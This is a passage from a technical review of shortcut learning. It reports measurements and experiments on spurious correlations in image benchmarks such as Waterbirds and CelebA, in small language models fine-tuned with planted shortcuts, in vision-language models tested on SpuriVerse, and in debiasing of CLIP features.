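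They also give a reason to expect low prevalence in natural data. Take two classes and two shortcut values, and let $p$ be the share of samples with the first value. If that value raises the probability of its class by $\delta$, the second value raises the probability of the other class by only

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Suppose half of all samples are positive, and a feature found in 5% of them raises the chance of a positive label from 50% to 98%. The feature's absence then raises the chance of a negative label by only 2.5 percentage points. Its presence and absence can both strongly predict the label only if the feature is about as common as the class it goes with, which is seldom true of natural features.

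The same measure can be applied to the standard datasets. Their group counts give these magnitudes, using natural logarithms and treating MultiNLI as contradictions against everything else:

| Dataset | Shortcut value | Share of samples | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Water | 26% | 0.96 |
| Waterbirds | Land | 74% | 0.43 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Male | 42% | 0.18 |
| CelebA (blond hair) | Female | 58% | 0.03 |
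| MultiNLI | Negation word | 7% | 0.41 |
| MultiNLI | No negation word | 93% | 0.003 |

At a threshold of 0.1, prevalence is 100% in Waterbirds, 42% in CelebA and 7% in MultiNLI. Yet standard training does badly on a rare group in all three, and worst in CelebA. The failure therefore doesn't need a dataset in which every sample is either aligned or conflicting. Low prevalence does limit how many samples it affects, as long as the data keep their usual mixture. (CelebA can look more like a purpose-built benchmark with a different label. Kuang and colleagues find the familiar pattern when the task is to detect heavy makeup.)

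### Repairs on milder biases

To test existing methods on more realistic data, Kuang and colleagues made new versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. In one, each colour or type of damage goes with its class in 50% of cases. In another, a single colour or type of damage goes with its class in 98% of cases, and the other nine are not tied to any class. The table gives accuracy on a balanced test set. "Modified" is their proposed version of Learning from Failure.

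| Training data | Digits: standard | Digits: Learning from Failure | Digits: modified | Objects: standard | Objects: Learning from Failure | Objects: modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |
| All ten values, 50% | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.2% | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |
| One value, 98% | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| All ten values, 98% | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% |

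Standard training loses only two to four points under the milder biases, compared with 41 points on digits and 32 on objects under the usual bias. Learning from Failure helps in the last row and hurts in the others. Three related methods also score below standard training on both milder versions.

The harm comes from bias-neutral samples. When only one colour is biased, about 90% of the images have a colour that doesn't indicate any particular digit, so the first network can fit them only by learning shapes. As its loss on them falls, the weighting formula gives them little weight in training the second network, even though they are the most useful images for learning the digits. Kuang and colleagues tracked the weights during training and found that neutral samples received too little weight.

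The modified method shuffles patches of each image while the first network trains. This destroys the digit's shape but leaves its colour, so the first network can learn little besides the shortcut. The method recovers nearly all the lost accuracy on digits but less on objects, perhaps because texture survives the shuffling. It also requires knowing which information to destroy. For hair colour in CelebA, it removes the colour from the images, and for text, it shuffles the words.

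Even the mildly biased datasets may be more biased than natural ones. With ten equally common digits, a colour that appears with one of them half the time has a magnitude of 0.37. That dataset would have a prevalence of 1 at the threshold used for COCO and COMPAS.

Average accuracy on neutral images can also hide errors. In the version with one biased colour, if all colours are equally common, 98% of the training images of one digit have that colour. Images of the same digit in other colours count as neutral, though the training set has hardly any. Overall accuracy on neutral images is 90.3%, but if the network recognises the other nine digits as well as it does after unbiased training, its accuracy on this digit in other colours would be about 56%.

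Existing debiasing methods have mixed results on natural datasets. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 45.6% to 73.1% on CelebA and from 50.9% to 59.5% on CivilComments, but lowered it from 76.4% to 73.0% on MultiNLI. These methods can therefore sometimes handle real biases, but it is risky to apply them without knowing how biased the data are.

### Errors in the Waterbirds labels

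Some of the labels in Waterbirds are also wrong. Three landbird species are labeled "waterbird" in the data, although the list of waterbird species in *Just Train Twice* contains only seabirds and waterfowl. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* shows how much this error affects scores, and credits earlier work with finding it.

The researchers made a version of the dataset that was meant to be harder, in which the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO unexpectedly had a higher worst-group accuracy on this version (91.7%) than on the original (90.6%). Restricting the waterbirds on land to waterfowl and seabirds had removed the mislabelled birds from that group. After the researchers corrected the labels in the original dataset, Group DRO reached 94.1% on it, higher than on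 the harder version.

A correction worth 3.5 points is large compared with the differences that researchers use to rank methods. In the same paper, the five methods that use group labels score between 89.2% and 90.8% on the uncorrected data. The errors matter most for waterbirds on land, because a landbird in a forest that is mislabelled as a waterbird looks like an ordinary aligned sample, and a model that correctly identifies it is marked wrong. But standard training has a gap of about 35 points between average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and most of that gap would remain after a correction of this size.

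Some Waterbirds backgrounds are also labelled as water when they mainly show sand or thick vegetation. A waterbird in such a picture counts as aligned even though the visible background suggests land. These labels may explain why the method in *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022), which guesses the groups, did better than Group DRO with the official groups only on Waterbirds.

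CUB, the collection that supplied the birds, also contains wrong species labels. *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC* (2020) dropped 252 images from its corrected version because their true species was not among CUB's 200. But confusing two kinds of gull, both waterbirds, would make no difference to Waterbirds, so the errors probably affect its scores less than their number suggests.

### Shortcuts planted in small language models

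Language models learn a lot about tasks like judging sentiment during pretraining, which might protect them from shortcuts in the fine-tuning data. Singh (2026) tested this in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, using Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, which have about a billion parameters each. The models classified sentences from film reviews (the SST-2 dataset) as positive or negative.

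One planted shortcut was capitalisation, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a prefix, "Speaker 1" for positive sentences and "Speaker 2" for negative ones. Singh applied the shortcut to between 0% and 99% of the training sentences and left the rest unchanged. Llama's accuracy on unaltered test sentences fell from 93.2% with no capitalisation shortcut to 49.0%, no better than guessing, when 99% of the training sentences had it. Gemma's accuracy fell from 91.8% to 60.2%.

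Much of the drop in accuracy came at the very end of the range. The table shows how many points lower accuracy was on unaltered sentences than on sentences with the capitalisation shortcut.

| Share of training sentences with the shortcut | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 14.4 | 17.4 |
| 95% | 17.8 | 19.0 |
| 99% | 51 | 39 |

These models trained on 2,000 sentences, so a 99% share left only 20 unaltered. In a separate run with 10,000 sentences, 100 of them unaltered, Llama reached 69.6% at the same share, while Gemma hardly changed, at 61.2%. For Llama, at least, the damage depends on more than the share.

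It is less clear whether the unaltered sentences were bias-conflicting. A review without a speaker prefix is neutral, because nothing in it points to the wrong answer. But the usual release of SST-2 is already in lower case, the form that goes with positive sentences. If Singh used that release, the unaltered negative sentences were bias-conflicting, and a model that relied only on capitalisation would classify every test sentence as positive. That would explain an accuracy near 50%.

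It might also explain why the prefix did less harm. Gemma still classified 84.2% of unaltered sentences correctly when 99% of its training sentences had a prefix. Singh offers a different explanation, based on linear classifiers that read the sentiment and the shortcut from the model's internal representation. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are the weights of these two classifiers, the measure of entanglement is

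$$\frac{|w_c^\top w_s|}{\|w_c\|\,\|w_s\|}$$

In the larger Llama runs it was 0.28 for capitalisation and 0.007 for the prefix, although the prefix was easy to read from the representation. On this account, a shortcut is harmful when its direction overlaps with the intended feature's direction.

Penalising the overlap during training raised accuracy for capitalisation and for a third shortcut, described below, but not for the prefix. The four reported gains, for two models and two shortcuts, are all exactly 10.0 points, which is a strange coincidence. The result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

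After the first stage of Just Train Twice on capitalisation, Llama misclassified only 7 of the 10,000 training sentences, so the method had almost no errors to use. The model had fitted nearly all the exceptions but still did poorly on new unaltered sentences, much as image networks do on Waterbirds.

The third shortcut occurs naturally in MultiNLI, where a second sentence that shares many words with the first is more likely to follow from it. Singh chose training pairs so that 99% fitted this pattern and 1% broke it. Llama scored 95.8% on pairs that fit the pattern and 81.1% on a balanced set, and Gemma scored 93.7% and 82.3%. These drops are much smaller than the one the capitalisation shortcut caused.

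### Code, prose and the language they are written in

Another experiment used no bias-conflicting samples in training. Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to tell code from prose on data where all the code was in Spanish and all the prose was in English. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted the passages by language.

They repeated this with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 features of text, including tone, jargon, capital letters and whether the passage contained lies. They gave each feature a single strength score, much like a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which of two features the model would follow in more than nine out of ten pairs that were not used to compute them. The ranking was similar in larger models and in models from other developers. Spelling tricks and language were strong features, while lying and sycophancy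 were weak. A classifier meant to detect lies could therefore easily learn a different feature that happens to distinguish its examples.

These results fit the view that models learn the easier feature first, since the two features predicted the label equally well. But which feature is easier depends on pretraining and on the method. The ranking of features differed between fine-tuning and linear classifiers trained on the model's internal activations. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually helped the fine-tuned model but barely affected the linear classifiers. When the researchers added counterexamples, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data. AI systems ran most of these experiments, and the researchers think at least one of their own conclusions is probably wrong, so the details deserve less confidence than the main pattern.

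### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Fine-tuning experiments start from a known correlation. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead looked for shortcuts that vision-language models, which answer questions about images, already had. They worked backwards from errors:

1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks. It got 11,225 wrong.
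2. They asked GPT-4o which errors came from a misleading feature in the image, which left 1,717, and human reviewers accepted 194 of these.
3. For each accepted question, they generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all twenty.
4. They kept the question if GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max was at least 30 points more accurate without the feature.

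This left 124 shortcuts. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and the model answers that it is raining. Yang and colleagues then tested 15 models on the original 124 questions, on the generated images with the misleading feature, and on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Original questions | Generated images | Ordinary questions |
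|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.1% | 51.5% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 37.9% | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| Guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model did better than guessing on the original questions, but each question was included because a strong model had got it wrong, so these scores exaggerate the models' weakness. The generated images are a fairer test, particularly for o3, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were not used to choose them. Those three models scored between 30 and 42 points lower on the generated images than on ordinary questions. The ordinary questions show different scenes, so some of the gap may reflect other kinds of difficulty. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to the accuracy of the leading models of late 2026.

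Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original questions from 16.1% to 25.0%. Warning the model about misleading features and asking it to describe them first raised accuracy to 41.9%, about the level of guessing.

Fine-tuning had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues split the questions by type of shortcut, so the test used only shortcuts that had not appeared in fine-tuning.

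| Fine-tuning data | Llama 3.2 11B, unseen shortcuts | Llama 3.2 11B, ordinary questions | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, unseen shortcuts | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original questions with shortcuts | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Generated images with shortcuts | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
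| Generated images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Training on some shortcuts also helped on others. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of looking at the whole scene instead of its most suggestive part. Another possibility is that they learned to avoid obvious answers, which are always wrong in the generated images. A model that did this would do well on every new shortcut but badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. Accuracy on ordinary questions did fall by 14 to 17 points. However, training on a mixture makes avoiding obvious answers less useful, and it kept most of the gain on unseen shortcuts, so this rule probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

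### What "aligned" means without group counts

In Waterbirds, anyone can count the pictures of waterbirds on water. But pretraining data contain billions of images or passages, with no fixed set of labels and no list of possible shortcuts. Yang and colleagues consider it impractical to label such data for every pair of features that might go together. Without those labels, no one can measure the aligned share or check whether umbrellas accompany rain in 60% of the relevant images or in 99%.

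We can still use Nam and colleagues' definition to sort individual samples if someone writes down the rule. Under the rule "an umbrella means rain", a picture of an umbrella in the rain is aligned and one of an umbrella in the sun is conflicting, whatever the pretraining data contained. But the definition doesn't show whether the rule held in those data.

SpuriVerse instead infers correlations from the model's behaviour. A sample counts as misleading if adding the feature makes models less accurate. This is a sensible way to find errors, but using aligned samples to explain them is then circular, because the errors themselves are the evidence for the correlation. Some of the errors may have nothing to do with correlations. The benchmark's categories include mistaking a mannequin for a person because the two look alike, and 37% of its shortcuts involve a model attending to whatever is most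 prominent in the picture. Models could make both kinds of mistake even if the pretraining data were perfectly balanced.

### Debiasing frozen CLIP features

Researchers also use pretrained models as fixed feature extractors and train a small classifier on top. A common choice is CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. Several methods try to remove shortcuts from CLIP's features. They give a language model only the class names and have it guess what the shortcut might be, then use text descriptions of the guess to find the corresponding direction in the features and remove it.

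Mertia and colleagues tested such methods on UrbanCars, whose two shortcuts are the background and an added object. The table gives accuracy on the worst group in which both shortcuts point to the wrong class. Each method trains the same kind of linear classifier on its modified features.

| Method | Shortcuts named by a language model | Correct shortcuts supplied |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 3.2% | 17.7% |
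| RoboShot | 8.1% | – |
| PRISM-mini | 11.3% | 21.0% |

A linear classifier on the unmodified features reached 38.7%, and all three methods did worse. Part of the reason is that the language model guessed the shortcuts badly. It can infer that city cars tend to appear on city streets, but general knowledge gives no reason to expect the added objects, which are there only because of how Li and colleagues built the dataset. Yet even with the correct shortcuts supplied, the methods still did worse than the unmodified features. Mertia and colleagues point out that the text directions for the two shortcuts overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58. Removing one leaves part of the other, and removing both can take away information about the car.

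Their own method needs no description of the shortcut. It looks for pairs of images from different classes that have very similar features. In UrbanCars, 18.1% of all cross-class pairs share a background or an object, compared with 94.8% of the 986 most similar pairs. The method learns a linear map that pushes these similar pairs apart while pulling dissimilar images of the same class together. A linear classifier on the mapped features reached 81.2% accuracy on the worst group, and average accuracy also rose, from 81.2% to 90.6%.

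A linear map can't add information that CLIP's features lack, so the features must already have distinguished the two kinds of car well enough. Last-layer retraining suggests the same about other pretrained networks.

### Shortcuts from pretraining and shortcuts from fine-tuning

Some of these experiments show where a shortcut came from. Singh's capitalisation rule must come from fine-tuning, because the same models classify unaltered sentences well when the fine-tuning data don't contain that rule. The SpuriVerse shortcuts were present before Yang and colleagues did any fine-tuning, so these shortcuts come from the models' original training, though not necessarily its first stage.

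CLIP allows a more direct comparison because it can classify images without training on the task, by picking the class whose text description is closest to the image. Errors made this way can't come from the biased training set. Mertia and colleagues report worst-group accuracy for this method and for a linear classifier trained on the biased data. One of their datasets, BAR, consists of photographs of six activities, each with a typical setting.

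| Dataset | Conflicting share in training | Text descriptions only | Linear classifier trained on the biased data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 37.6% | 78.0% |
| BFFHQ | 5% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| BAR | 1% | 74.7% | 70.4% |
| BAR | 5% | 74.7% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 39.6% | 73.7% |

On BFFHQ and Waterbirds, training on biased data greatly improved worst-group accuracy, because what the classifier learned about age and birds outweighed the harm from the bias. Comparing the rows shows the effect of the bias. CLIP's features are the same in every row, so the 14-point difference on BFFHQ must come from the downstream training data. On BAR, a classifier trained with 1% conflicting samples did worse than one with no downstream training.

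When CLIP classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions, low accuracy is weaker evidence that it learned a shortcut in pretraining, because the descriptions may be poor. On UrbanCars, this approach scored 0% on the worst group and 50% overall. CLIP could have got those scores by relying on the background and the co-occurring object, or by giving nearly every picture the same label.

CLIP's features are better evidence. In UrbanCars, two images of the same kind of car on the same background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing only the kind of car lowers it to 0.584. CLIP had never trained on UrbanCars, so pretraining alone made its features depend on the background almost as much as on the car. A general-purpose network needs to represent backgrounds because they matter for some tasks. Pretraining made the background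 easy for the classifier to use, but it becomes a shortcut only when the downstream labels correlate with it, as they did in this biased training set.
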